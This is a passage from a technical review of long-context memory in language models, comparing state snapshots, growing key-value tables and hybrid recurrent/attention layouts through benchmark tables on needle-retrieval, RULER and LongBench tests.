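Small differences in these tests mean little because Guo and colleagues trained each language model only once. Their 21-layer transformer scored 16.6% on S1 at 16,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues trained a 21-layer transformer with the same number of weights on the same amount of text from the same collection, and it scored 100%.

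MARCH used the same training set-up, with about 790 million weights. Its average over six needle tests was 59.6% at 4,000 tokens, 55.0% at 8,000 and 39.5% at 16,000. Across the six tests and four lengths up to 32,000 tokens, it beat both ordinary and log-linear Gated DeltaNet in 19 of 24 cases and tied the better one in the other five. At 32,000 tokens, twice the training length, the transformers and log-linear Gated DeltaNet scored zero on all six tests, while MARCH still found every needle in S1 and some in each of the others. Limited storage can't explain the transformers' failure, just as it can't explain that of the softmax model in *Fixed State, Long Reach*. Log-linear attention reaches a new segment length at 32,000 tokens, and the weight for that length is untrained. MARCH uses the same routing for every snapshot, so extra snapshots don't need new weights.

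The spacing of snapshots can change after training. Zhang and colleagues took the model they had trained with a snapshot every 512 tokens and varied the spacing in use:

| Snapshots kept | Number at 16,000 tokens | Needle average, 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 64 tokens | 256 | 63.3 | 55.0 | 39.7 | 46.0 |
| Every 256 tokens | 64 | 62.8 | 56.2 | 40.8 | 47.5 |
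| Every 512 tokens | 32 | 59.6 | 55.0 | 39.5 | 44.6 |
| Every 2,048 tokens | 8 | 51.0 | 40.3 | 34.0 | 23.2 |
| Logarithmic | 6 | 52.2 | 39.6 | 33.1 | 22.4 |

Eight equally spaced snapshots did about as well as six logarithmically spaced ones, so in this test the number of snapshots mattered more than their arrangement. Taking snapshots more often than every 256 tokens barely improved the results. Frequent snapshots may also use more memory than a transformer's cache. If this model's keys and values both have 256 numbers per head, a snapshot every 128 tokens takes as much memory as the cache, and one every 64 tokens takes twice as much.

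MARCH trains faster than a well-optimised softmax model at 64,000 tokens and above. At 128,000 tokens, reading only the four best snapshots per token more than doubles its speed, though plain Gated DeltaNet is still faster. This lowered scores only slightly on most tests, but the average on needle tests at 16,000 tokens fell from 39.5% to 31.2%.

### Mixed results on other long texts

The LongBench scores that Behrouz and colleagues list don't support their claim that every snapshot version improved on its base model. The table shows some of the 14 tasks, with equal segments and weighted reading.

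| Task | Deep Linear Attention | With snapshots | Titans | With snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (questions after worked examples) | 23.5 | 28.2 | 26.2 | 49.7 |
| HotPotQA (questions on several documents) | 11.8 | 18.2 | 15.6 | 21.4 |
| TREC (classifying questions) | 4.8 | 25.7 | 37.1 | 14.8 |
| Qasper (questions on research papers) | 17.5 | 10.3 | 12.5 | 9.4 |
| MultiNews (summarising news) | 5.1 | 6.9 | 11.8 | 3.1 |
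| LCC (completing code) | 38.4 | 32.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 |
| Average of all 14 tasks | 15.1 | 19.0 | 19.5 | 19.8 |

With snapshots, Deep Linear Attention got worse on three tasks and Titans on five, and the average for Titans barely changed. All four snapshot versions of Titans did worse on the same five tasks, so chance in a single snapshot run can't explain the drops, although an unusually lucky run of the base model could. The tasks alone don't explain them either, because on TREC snapshots sharply improved Deep Linear Attention but sharply hurt Titans. The transformer averaged only 17.5, less than Titans without snapshots, which makes LongBench a poor measure of recall for models of this size.

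On six recall-heavy tests with inputs cut to various lengths, snapshots raised the average score from 30.5 to 38.0 for Deep Linear Attention and from 31.8 to 40.5 for Titans, close to the transformer's 41.0. But on one of the tests, FDA, with up to 16,000 tokens of input, Titans with snapshots scored 52.6 and the transformer scored 71.0.

MARCH scored higher than plain Gated DeltaNet on all 12 LongBench tasks that Zhang and colleagues ran. It averaged 14.9, compared with 11.9 for Gated DeltaNet and 13.8 and 15.4 for their two transformers. One possible reason for the steadier gains is that its snapshots can't take weight away from the current state. On six recall tests, however, MARCH averaged only 23.3, compared with 19.2 for Gated DeltaNet and 31.3 and 33.2 for the transformers.

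### More room, less forgetting or better training?

Extra capacity probably doesn't explain most of these gains. By the one-in-36 rule, a state of 131,072 numbers can hold about 3,600 pairs, so a segment of 256 or 512 tokens would fill only a small part of it. Five such states could hold every pair of neighbouring tokens in a 16,000-token text, yet MARCH did much better with 32 snapshots than with eight.

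Hwang and colleagues placed the one useful passage at different points in a 16,000-token text. A model with a single state did well only when the passage came near the end. When the model kept snapshots and weighted them using average keys, accuracy depended much less on the passage's position. This fits the idea that snapshots preserve early facts, which forget gates and later writes can erase from the state long before it is full.

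Training matters at least as much. Hwang and colleagues started from ordinary single-state models and trained them further on 2 billion tokens of long text, a tenth of it with needle-like lookups added. They then trained them on 60 million tokens, half of which were synthetic question answering. They gave a single-state version the same training. The table shows the average over eight RULER tests at 16,000 tokens. The snapshot versions used segments of 256 tokens.

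| Version | Gated DeltaNet, 1.3 billion weights | Mamba-2, 780 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 13.0 | 0.3 |
| One state | 49.6 | 54.0 |
| Snapshots, weights from the current token only | 54.6 | 69.6 |
| Snapshots, weights from average keys | 57.9 | 71.2 |
| Snapshots, weights from average and variance | 62.7 | 76.2 |

The extra training without any snapshots accounts for 36.6 of the 49.7 points gained by Gated DeltaNet and 53.7 of the 75.9 gained by Mamba-2. The training exercises resembled the tests, so the scores probably overstate how well all of these versions perform.

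Snapshots still helped after this training. On S3, the training raised the single-state Gated DeltaNet only from 4.2% to 10.8%. Snapshots weighted using average keys reached 21.2%, and adding the variance raised this to 47.0%. Both snapshot versions split the text into the same segments, so most of the gain from adding the variance came from finding the right snapshot.

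## What changes when the state grows on a schedule?

A snapshot adds a whole copy of the state to the record, while Key-Value Means (Goldstein et al.) adds individual rows, up to a limit set by a growth schedule. Each row holds a key and a value, like an entry in a key-value cache, but many tokens can share one row. The layer reads the rows with softmax attention, so it behaves much like a transformer with a shortened cache.

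### Merge what is familiar, keep what is new

The layer processes a text in blocks of 256 tokens. For the current block and the one before it, it keeps every key and value, as a transformer would. When the older block leaves this window, the layer works its tokens into a table of rows:

1. It compares each leaving token's key with the keys of all stored rows and notes the highest similarity.
2. It looks up how many rows the schedule now allows. If there is room for n more, the n tokens that least resemble any stored row get rows of their own.
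3. Every other token merges into the row with the most similar key. The layer multiplies the token's key and value by a learned factor, the merge gate, and adds them to the row's running sums.

The first block to leave the window becomes the first 256 rows. The layer answers a query with one softmax over all the rows and the window.

Suppose the table holds the value (5, 2) under key (1, 0) and the value (7, 1) under key (0, 1). Three tokens with keys (0.96, 0.28), (0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0) leave the window, and the schedule allows one new row. Their highest similarities to the existing keys are 0.96, 0.8 and 0, so the third token gets the row because it is the least similar. The first token merges into the first row. If its value is (9, 4) and its merge gate is 1, the row's value becomes (14, 6), and neither original value can be recovered.

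This is interference again, but unlike in linear attention, only tokens in the same row disturb each other.

Each row is a sum, so its length depends on how many tokens it combines and how closely their vectors align. The layer therefore normalises the keys before each read and rescales each value to the length it had when the row was created. It also removes position information from a key before merging it, so a match doesn't depend on how far back the token was.

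In a model of 120 million weights with a constant 256 rows, the S2 needle score at 4,000 tokens was 88.8%. It fell to 33.8% without the merge gate and to 14.4% without the rescaling of values, although the number of rows was the same.

### How fast the table grows

Goldstein and colleagues compared a table fixed at 256 rows with one that may have 16√N rows after N tokens.

| Tokens read | Rows, fixed | Rows, 16√N | Tokens per row, fixed | Tokens per row, 16√N |
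|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 256 | 1,024 | 16 | 4 |
| 8,192 | 256 | 1,448 | 32 | 5.7 |
| 16,384 | 256 | 2,048 | 64 | 8 |
| 32,768 | 256 | 2,896 | 128 | 11.3 |

The state gains rows more slowly as the text gets longer. Around the 4,000th token, about 32 of the 256 tokens in each block get their own row, and around the 32,000th, only about 11 do.

Even the fixed version uses a fairly large amount of memory. In a layer with 8 heads of 128 numbers each, like the one in Lindqvist and Orvieto's models, a row takes 2,048 numbers, the same as one token in a key-value cache. The 256 rows and the 512-token window together take 1.6 million numbers, 12 times as many as a linear attention state of the same shape. At 32,768 tokens, the growing version takes 7 million numbers and the full cache takes 67 million.

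By the counting argument, a record that grows with the square root of the text's length can't hold an arbitrarily long random text. But at 16 bits per number, the rows of this one layer have enough bits for about a billion random tokens. At ordinary lengths, the number of tokens that have to share a row matters more than the total number of bits.

### Repeated filler and filler that is always new

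Goldstein and colleagues trained models with 350 million weights on 7.8 billion tokens, in texts of 8,000 tokens each. The table shows the percentage of needles each model found. The "window only" model has no rows and attends to at most the last 768 tokens.

| Test and length | Window only | RWKV-7 | Fixed, 256 rows | Growing, 16√N rows | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, 4,000 | 18.6 | 99.6 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
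| S1, 8,000 | 8.2 | 98.2 | 99.8 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| S1, 16,000 | 3.8 | 93.8 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 51.8 |
| S1, 32,000 | 2.6 | 12.6 | 98.8 | 98.4 | 22.4 |
| S2, 4,000 | 19.0 | 21.6 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| S2, 8,000 | 10.2 | 7.0 | 75.6 | 97.2 | 99.8 |
| S2, 16,000 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 71.0 | 45.2 |
| S2, 32,000 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 17.0 | 20.8 |
| S3, 4,000 | 19.0 | 3.0 | 69.6 | 97.6 | 98.2 |
| S3, 8,000 | 5.2 | 0.6 | 18.6 | 95.0 | 72.2 |
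| S3, 16,000 | 5.6 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 77.6 | 37.6 |
| S3, 32,000 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 36.6 | 5.8 |

The window-only model finds the needle about as often as the needle falls within its window. The window holds 768 tokens, which is 19% of a 4,096-token text and 2% of a 32,768-token one, and the model's scores are close to these percentages. The fixed version scores 3.6% on S2 at 16,000 tokens, no better than a window alone would, so its 256 rows were contributing nothing by then.

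At 8,000 tokens, RWKV-7 found 98.2% of the needles when the filler was the repeated sentences of S1, but 7.0% when it was the essays of S2. Goldstein and colleagues' explanation is that a model can store repeated filler in the same parts of its state each time, but can't do this with filler that is always new.

When a sentence repeats, each token has nearly the same key as its earlier copy, so it merges into the same row of the table and barely changes that row's direction. The other rows don't change. In the fixed version, even the needle has to merge into one of the 256 rows from the start of the text. It still survives 32,000 tokens of repeated filler, presumably because little else merges into the same row. An essay keeps adding tokens that don't closely resemble any earlier one, and each of them has to merge into some row.

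The explanation fits the scores, but it doesn't show that the task requires a large record. The merge gate can go almost to zero, so a layer that had learned to ignore the essay could keep the needle in a few rows. With a growing table, the model depends less on having learned what to ignore.

### What else could explain the gain?

At 16,000 tokens, the growing version scored 71.0% on S2 and full attention scored 45.2%, although full attention had every token in its cache. Full attention's score fell almost as much on repeated filler, to 51.8%, so the length itself probably caused the drop. These models had never trained on texts longer than 8,000 tokens.

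Softmax models can quickly adapt to texts longer than those they were trained on. Brösamle (2026), in *Latest Exact Match Attention*, trained one with 834 million weights on texts of 2,048 tokens. Its loss was 2.51 nats at that length and 6.75 at 16,384 tokens. After another billion tokens of training on the longer texts, the loss at 16,384 fell to 2.48. Similar additional training might have removed the growing version's lead over full attention.

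Position information also changes the results. Goldstein and colleagues tested two models that alternate full attention with short-window layers. With position information in the full-attention layers, the S2 score was 52.0% at 16,000 tokens and 23.6% at 32,000, while without it the scores were 99.0% and 0.0%. Key-Value Means removes position information from its rows, which may help it at unfamiliar lengths whether or not the table grows.

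The scores at 8,000 tokens and below are therefore more informative. At 8,000 tokens, growth raised the S2 score from 75.6% to 97.2% and the S3 score from 18.6% to 95.0%. Both versions treat positions the same way and had the same training. But the growing table was 5.7 times as large at that point, so the comparison shows that more rows help but gives little evidence about whether it matters when they are added.

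Crowding in the rows can't explain the growing version's decline. At 4,000 tokens, the fixed version had 16 tokens per row and still found 99.0% of the S2 needles. At 32,000 tokens, the growing version had only about 11 tokens per row and found 17.0%. At that length, the table has twice as many rows as it ever had in training, and the softmax has to pick the right one among all of them.

Model size matters too. At 8,000 tokens, the growing version with 120 million weights found 52.4% of the S2 needles, while the larger model found 75.6% with only 256 rows. The small growing model scored 19.0% at 16,000 tokens and was close to the window-only floor at 32,000. Both models are tiny by current standards, and a larger one might learn to use a fixed table better.

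S3 is a poor test of the effect of filler because it also changes the needle. *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) tested models of 340 million weights on texts of only 1,000 tokens, where filler has little chance to degrade retrieval. Gated DeltaNet found 38.4% of the seven-digit numbers but only 0.4% of the random identifiers, while softmax attention scored at least 93% on both. Long random strings are therefore hard for some recurrent models even in short texts. However, the growing version of Key-Value Means did better on S3 than on S2 beyond 8,000 tokens. Perhaps random identifiers differ more from essay text than numbers do, and so get their own rows more often.

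Growing the state helped less outside single-needle tests. On the full RULER collection at 4,000 tokens, the fixed version averaged 33.2, the growing one 38.6 and full attention 47.2. On the LongBench tasks with worked examples, the fixed version scored 23.7, the growing one 25.0, full attention 25.1 and RWKV-7 23.2.

### Speed

Goldstein and colleagues timed the attention step of a single layer with 32 128-dimensional heads on an AMD GPU. The table shows how many times faster than full attention each version was at 32,768 tokens, and the length at which it first became faster.

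| Operation | Fixed, 256 rows | Growing, 16√N rows |
|---|---|---|
| Generating a token | 29.8 times (from 1,000 tokens) | 7.9 times (from 1,000 tokens) |
| Reading a prompt | 4.6 times (from 8,000 tokens) | 1.8 times (from 16,000 tokens) |
| Backward pass in training | 8.0 times (from 4,000 tokens) | 3.3 times (from 8,000 tokens) |

Generation speeds up by about as much as the sizes suggest, since the growing version compares each query with about 3,400 keys instead of 32,768. Prompt processing speeds up much less because the layer also has to compare every leaving token with all the rows and update the table one block at a time. The extra comparisons bring the total to roughly a quarter of full attention's. The timings leave out the rest of the layer, so a whole model would speed up by less.

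### A schedule that levels off

Alonso, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Online Vector Quantized Attention*, use a similar update. Tokens that least resemble the stored rows get new rows, and the rest merge into the nearest one. Their schedule approaches a ceiling of N rows. After t tokens, the table has

N_t = tN / (t + N)

With a ceiling of 1,024 rows, the table has 512 rows after 1,024 tokens, 910 after 8,192 and 993 after 32,768. It grows quickly at first and then hardly at all, so on a very long text the model behaves like one with a fixed-size state.

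Each row stores the average key and average value of its tokens, along with the number of tokens. When the layer reads the table, it adds the logarithm of that number to the row's score. A row that stands for 50 tokens then gets 50 times the weight of a one-token row with the same key, the same total that softmax attention would give 50 separate tokens with that key.

The older method this builds on fixed the table's keys during training, and the model filled in only the values as it read. Alonso and colleagues found that its recall began to fail before the training length of 4,000 tokens, and that adding more keys helped less and less. The fixed keys were a poor fit for the keys of a new text, and learning them from the text itself removed much of the error.

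To test recall, they filled texts with random keys and values of eight tokens each. They trained models of about 77 million weights on texts of up to 4,000 tokens, with a ceiling of 2,000 rows. Raising the ceiling without retraining improved recall, and with ceilings of 16,000 and 20,000 rows it nearly matched full attention on texts of 64,000 tokens. By the formula, those tables held about 12,800 and 15,200 rows, between a fifth and a quarter of the number of tokens.

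This is better evidence for the effect of size than the comparison between the two versions of Key-Value Means, because the weights were identical and only the number of rows changed. However, the texts contained only random pairs, any of which might be the answer, and a large record helps most on that kind of text.

Goldstein and colleagues also tested this method in their own 350-million-weight models, with a ceiling of 1,024 rows. They alternated it with layers of short-window attention, and built a Key-Value Means hybrid with the same schedule and layout.

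| Model | Rows at 16,000 tokens | S2, 8,000 | S2, 16,000 | S3, 8,000 | S3, 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Vector Quantized Attention, half the layers | 964 | 51.2 | 17.6 | 32.4 | 8.6 |
| Key-Value Means, half the layers | 964 | 97.0 | 47.6 | 77.8 | 28.8 |
| Key-Value Means, every layer | 2,048 | 97.2 | 71.0 | 95.0 | 77.6 |

With the same schedule, the two update rules differ by 46 points on S2 at 8,000 tokens, about twice what growth added to Key-Value Means at that length. The team that invented one design tested both, so the other may not have had its best settings. A schedule sets only the size of the table, and recall also depends on how the layer merges and reads the rows.

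State size matters even less for predicting ordinary text. On textbook chapters of at least 32,768 tokens, Key-Value Means with a constant 256 rows had a lower loss than the hybrid with Online Vector Quantized Attention. The growing version did best among the designs without full attention.

### Would a fixed table of the final size do as well?

A fixed table of 2,896 rows would take the same memory at 32,768 tokens as the 16√N schedule. Goldstein and colleagues didn't train such a model, but the update rule shows how it would behave. The table would give each token its own row until it filled up, after about 2,900 tokens, and the other 30,000 would all have to merge. Under the 16√N schedule, the table has only about 860 rows at that point, which leaves about 2,000 for later text.

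The square-root schedule also takes less arithmetic to read than the fixed table. Over a whole text, its queries read two thirds as many rows in total as they would from a table that starts at its final size. The schedule doesn't require knowing the text's length in advance, and short texts take very little arithmetic.

Alonso and colleagues came closest to testing the timing of growth. They replaced their schedule with one that adds the same number of rows in every block. Recall of random pairs beyond 4,000 tokens got clearly worse, so having the rows early was better on that test. On books, the even schedule did worse than the original at short lengths but slightly better at very long ones. The best timing seems to depend on where the useful material lies, and an even schedule might do better on a single needle at a random position than it did on lists of pairs.

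A fixed table can also be so large that its limit hardly matters. The 1.4-billion-weight Sparse Delta Memory model has 57,600 slots per head, which a 16√N schedule wouldn't reach until about 13 million tokens. The 8-billion-weight version slightly beat full attention on S3, but Cabannes and colleagues had trained it further on texts of 128,000 tokens, so the test lengths were close to those it had seen in training, which wasn't true of Key-Value Means at 32,000 tokens.

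That version needs its 16 gigabytes of state even for a single sentence, so a growing table can save a lot of memory when most texts are short. For a single very long text, nothing so far shows that growing the table is better than starting with a large one.

### Letting the text set the size

A schedule gives a repetitive log file as many rows as a dense contract of the same length. Goldstein and colleagues considered adding a row whenever a token's similarity to the table falls below a threshold, but chose a schedule because it was simpler.

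*Context by Distinct Information* (Pal and Rojkova, 2026) does use a threshold. A stream of 150,000 diagnosis codes from medical claims contained 3,981 distinct codes, and the paper's table ended up with 3,933 rows. Using these rows, the method identified the broad category of a code 98.9% of the time. A cache that kept only a quarter as many entries and discarded the rest did so 30% of the time.

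The saving depends on how much the input repeats. If every item is new, the table grows as fast as a full cache. In small models that read ordinary text one character at a time, in pieces of 512 characters, 49% of the tokens passed the threshold, so the table was only halved. The loss was about the same as with full attention (2.01 against 2.03 bits per character, well within the variation between runs).

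*The risk of KV cache compression* (2026) treats the same dependence mathematically. It relates the smallest error possible with a shortened cache to how compressible the text is for future queries. A schedule based only on the number of tokens cannot account for this compressibility.

Brösamle goes further and removes the similarity comparison. Each head turns its keys and queries into codes of 64 plus or minus signs. A query returns the value of the latest token whose code matches exactly, or zero if none does. The record is then a dictionary in which a token with a new code adds an entry and a token with an existing code overwrites the old value.

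The explanation for repeated filler can be proved for this design. In a model with L layers, the dictionaries stop changing after at most L repetitions of the same sentence, so further repetitions don't change the answer. A model with 309 million weights scored between 54% and 57% on S1 at every length tested.

On ordinary text, the dictionaries keep growing, and larger models add entries faster. The table gives the average number of entries per head, next to the 16√N schedule.

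| Tokens read | 16√N | 29 million weights | 309 million weights | 834 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,024 | 84 | 340 | 558 |
| 32,768 | 2,896 | 251 | 1,358 | 3,099 |
| 262,144 | 8,192 | 700 | 5,249 | 18,189 |
| Growth over the whole range | 8 times | 8.3 times | 15 times | 33 times |

The smallest model's dictionaries grow almost exactly with the square root of the text length N, while the largest model's grow roughly as N^0.84. If larger models distinguish more items in the same text, a square-root schedule that suits a model with 350 million weights may be too slow for a much larger one. But dictionary size only measures how many distinct codes the heads produce, and many of those codes may never be useful. In the largest model, 56 of the 576 heads never found a match.

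Each token needs only one lookup and one write per head, so generation stays about as fast as with Gated DeltaNet until the dictionaries near the limit of the memory set aside for them. In models where every query reads the whole table, generation slows as the table grows. The dictionaries can be stored in ordinary main memory, which is cheaper than the memory on a graphics processor.

The weak point is training, because exact matching gives no gradient to learn from. Brösamle instead trained with a smooth substitute that gradually hardens into exact matching, which makes training take as much computation as full attention. The largest model predicted text only as well as a softmax model with 55% of its weights. When a rare phrase returned after a long gap, its earlier appearance lowered the model's loss by 2.1 nats, compared with 0.7 for Gated DeltaNet. On the harder RULER tests, both models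 were rarely right, though Gated DeltaNet was right more often.

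## How much full attention do hybrid models need for long-range recall?

Most developers who use recurrent layers also add some full attention. In these hybrid models, most layers keep a fixed-size state, and a few use softmax attention with a key-value cache that grows with every token. In principle one such layer is enough, since Wen and colleagues proved that a single transformer layer on top of recurrent ones removes the recurrent limit on retrieval. Released hybrids use full attention in about one layer in twelve to one in four. One cache already has an entry for every token, so the extra layers must serve some purpose other than storing the text.

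### What one layer in four costs

Suppose five of the 20 layers in Lindqvist and Orvieto's language models used full attention. The model would store 5 × 2,048 = 10,240 numbers for each token, plus 15 × 131,072, or about 2 million, that don't depend on the length of the text. At two bytes per number, that gives:

| Tokens read | Full attention in all 20 layers | Full attention in 5 of 20 | Hybrid's share |
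|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 42 MB | 14 MB | 34% |
| 4,096 | 336 MB | 88 MB | 26% |
| 131,072 | 10.7 GB | 2.7 GB | 25% |
| 1,048,576 | 85.9 GB | 21.5 GB | 25% |

After about 200 tokens, the attention cache takes more memory than the recurrent states. From then on, the hybrid's memory use grows in proportion to the text, as a transformer's does, but the hybrid can read a text about four times as long as a transformer can in the same memory. Its total reading time still grows with the square of the text's length. At long context, the full-attention layers take most of the time to generate each token, according to *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026).

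*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the state size of each type of layer in a model with 7 billion weights. At 32,768 tokens, a full-attention layer takes 512 megabytes, or 128 megabytes if groups of four heads share their keys and values. Attention over a sliding window of 4,096 tokens takes 16 megabytes with the same sharing, and a Gated DeltaNet layer, which is recurrent, takes about 1 megabyte. Sharing keys and values therefore saves about as much memory as replacing three of every four full-attention layers with recurrent ones, and a model can do both.

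### Recall and the share of attention layers

The broadest test of the ratio of recurrent to full-attention layers comes from Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*. They trained 72 models, half with 340 million weights and half with 1.3 billion, using six kinds of recurrent layer. The ratios ran from 24:1 to 3:1, and they also trained purely recurrent models and transformers. The small models recalled too little to compare, so the recall scores below are RULER averages for the larger models, covering four of the six designs. The last column averages general language tests over all six designs and both sizes.

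| Recurrent to full-attention layers | Gated DeltaNet | DeltaNet | HGRN-2 | Gated Linear Attention | Average recall | Language tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No full attention | 35.6 | 32.0 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 25.6 | 47.2 |
| 24:1 | 34.1 | 41.7 | 30.3 | 29.3 | 33.8 | 47.6 |
| 12:1 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 36.8 | 28.8 | 34.0 | 47.8 |
| 6:1 | 42.5 | 37.1 | 43.4 | 33.0 | 39.0 | 48.0 |
| 3:1 | 43.6 | 42.6 | 39.5 | 33.2 | 39.7 | 47.9 |

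The transformer scored 42.3 on recall. In the hybrids, recall rises by 8 points with the first few full-attention layers, and by another 6 as the ratio of other layers to full-attention layers falls from 24:1 to 3:1. Language scores barely change. Wang and colleagues write that recall nearly doubles between 24:1 and 3:1, but their averages rise by only about a sixth.

The individual columns are too noisy to identify the best ratio of attention layers. DeltaNet did better with one attention layer in 25 than with one in seven, and Gated DeltaNet did slightly better with no attention layers than with one in 25. There were 36 models at each size for about 30 configurations, so few configurations could have been trained more than once.

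The models were also trained with a context of only 2,048 tokens, and the transformer is a weak baseline. It retrieved 55.9% of single needles, while the 3:1 Gated DeltaNet hybrid retrieved 87.5%. The transformer did better on question answering, scoring 41.2% to the hybrid's 30.0%.

Two of the six designs, RetNet and HGRN, had recall near zero even in hybrids. RetNet shrinks its state by a fixed factor at every step, and HGRN keeps only a vector while the others keep a matrix. With the same number of caches, a hybrid's recall can therefore range from near zero to a transformer's level, depending on its recurrent layers.

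Merrill and colleagues also compared ratios of attention to recurrent layers, at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion weights, but they measured how well the models predicted text. At the largest size, the error in bits per byte was 0.674 with attention in half the layers, 0.669 with a quarter and 0.675 with an eighth. The transformer had 0.682, and the purely recurrent Gated DeltaNet had 0.677. Their released model uses attention in a quarter of its layers, and they note that the exact ratio matters less than mixing the two kinds of layer at all.

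That may be true of prediction, but distant recall affects such a small share of tokens that it barely changes the average loss, so these tests give little guidance on how much attention recall needs. The same is true of the comparison of placements, where attention at every fourth layer did slightly better than attention concentrated in the middle (0.669 against 0.672).

### Why a few heads can do the lookup

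Bick and colleagues found paired retrieval heads that explain how so little attention can help so much. The gather head does local work, which a recurrent layer can do reasonably well, but the aggregate head must choose sharply among many distant positions. In one of their tests, the model reads a dictionary with one entry per line, such as "scallops:84", and must return the value for a given key.

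With a dictionary of 20 entries, the 8-billion-weight transformer Llama-3.1 answered 85.6% of queries correctly. Removing one gather head lowered this to 76%, and removing one aggregate head instead lowered it to 62%. The aggregate head mattered more as the dictionary grew.

Training tends to put the aggregation in a hybrid model's attention layers. Zamba2, which has 7 billion weights, has six Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer. Bick and colleagues blocked the lookup step in nine of its attention heads and left the Mamba-2 layers unchanged. The model's score on the multiple-choice exam MMLU fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, where guessing gives 25%, while its scores on tests of general knowledge stayed at about 70%.

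One study found that attention helps a recurrent model most when it fills the role of a retrieval head. Its Mamba-2 copy of Llama-3.1 scored 33% on MMLU, against 67% for the original. Restoring the original attention in one middle layer raised the copy's score to 50%.

Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, used this to build hybrids. They took the 1-billion-weight Llama-3.2, switched off each of its 512 attention heads in turn, and ranked the heads by how much the score on a dictionary test dropped. They kept the top few, replaced the rest with recurrent heads, and trained the result to imitate the original. The table compares this method with keeping whole attention layers at regular intervals. "Share of original" is the average score on five retrieval-heavy tests, relative to the original model.

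| Full attention kept | Heads | SWDE | Share of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 27.7 | 49% |
| Ten highest-ranked heads | 10 | 71.1 | 95% |
| Layers 1, 6 and 11 | 96 | 50.9 | 82% |
| Layers 4, 9 and 14 | 96 | 70.7 | 96% |
| Layers 1, 5, 9 and 13 | 128 | 61.1 | 89% |
| Layers 2, 6, 10 and 14 | 128 | 75.6 | 98% |
| All layers | 512 | 75.3 | 98% |

Three well-placed full-attention layers did better than four badly placed ones, and ten well-chosen heads came close to the two better layouts. A ratio such as 3:1 therefore predicts recall less well than it appears to. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) likewise treats which layers keep full attention as the central question once their number is fixed.

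Keeping 2% of the attention heads cuts memory at 4,096 tokens from 134.2 megabytes to 11.0, or about 8% of the original. The saving is smaller than the head count suggests because Llama's heads share keys and values in groups of four, and the ten retained heads don't. The 11.0 megabytes is also for a recurrent state one eighth of the usual size. In a test with 20 attention heads, shrinking the state that far cut the model's share of the original score from 96% to 90%. With ten heads and the full state, the hybrid would need about 14.6 megabytes, still less than half of the 35.8 for a hybrid that keeps a quarter of the layers.

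Ten heads may not be enough for other models or tasks. The heads came from a transformer that had already learned to retrieve, so the result doesn't show that a hybrid trained from scratch would learn equally good ones. The models were small, and the dictionary test might miss heads that matter for questions with several steps. Tests such as SWDE are short, at roughly 1,300 tokens in Lindqvist and Orvieto's version, so these results don't measure recall over 100,000 tokens.

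### What the recurrent layers still do

A cache is useful only if the model sends it the right query. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) traces where that query comes from in two families of released hybrids, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and IBM's Granite 4.0. The prompt lists eight pairs such as "mango=wood", and the model must give the value of one key.

The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 has 32 layers, in groups of three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one softmax attention layer. When Zeng and colleagues cut the network off after each layer in turn, retrieval scores stayed at chance until a softmax attention layer a little past the middle, then jumped to two thirds of the full model's score.

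The three recurrent layers just before the attention layer determine which dictionary entry the model retrieves. Zeng and colleagues ran two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, and copied the output of those three layers at the final position from one run into the other. In 99 of 100 pairs, the model then answered the question from the run that the output was copied from. Copying from any other recurrent block had no effect. Copying only the block's recurrent state also redirected the answer, so the state encodes which key the question asks about. This takes only a few bits, far fewer than storing the dictionary.

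Without those three layers, the 9-billion-weight model still answered correctly. The softmax layer's attention to the right entry dropped from 83% to 6%, but two later softmax layers retrieved the answer. The same removal cut accuracy to 13% in a Qwen3.5 with 0.8 billion weights and to zero in a Granite with 1 billion weights, which has only four softmax layers out of 40. One benefit of extra attention layers may therefore be that later layers can retrieve an entry that an earlier one missed.

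This may also explain why RetNet failed in the study by Wang and colleagues. They attribute the failure to its fixed decay, which they say loses distant cues, but a hybrid's attention layers have those cues in their caches. Perhaps RetNet's layers don't produce keys and queries that the attention layers can match. Nobody has tested this directly.

The state's size seems to matter less for recall once attention is present. Sieberling and colleagues modified a 3:1 hybrid of Gated DeltaNet and softmax attention in two ways. One version doubled the key-value cache by sharing keys and values among fewer heads, and the other made the recurrent states four times as large. The larger-state version predicted text better at every length and did best on needle tests. The larger-cache version led only on the set of recall tasks, by a margin within the variation between runs. It also needed more memory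 than the larger-state version beyond about 4,600 tokens, and almost twice as much at 64,000.

### When a key means different things in different places

Real text often gives the same key several values. Shoppers pay with dollars in one country and pounds in another, and a timetable lists a different lesson for Alice each morning. Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Long-Context Limitations of State-Space Models via Context-Dependent Sparse Attention*, turn this into a test called joint recall. For example, a model reads

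A a 3 b 2 B b 4 a 1

where the capital letters are contexts, the small letters are keys and the numbers are values. It must then answer for B and a, B and b, A and b, and A and a. The right answers are 1, 4, 2 and 3.

By the counting bound, a joint-recall table with n values needs no more storage than n ordinary key-value pairs. But the lookup is harder, because the context appears only once, at the start of its block, and may be far from the key.

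Zhan and colleagues propose combining recurrent layers with sparse attention, in which each query attends to at most a fixed number k of keys. The version they analyse uses locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to put similar vectors in the same bucket. The layer compares each key and query with a set of random directions and assigns it to the bucket of the direction it matches best. Each query then attends only to the k most recent keys in its bucket.

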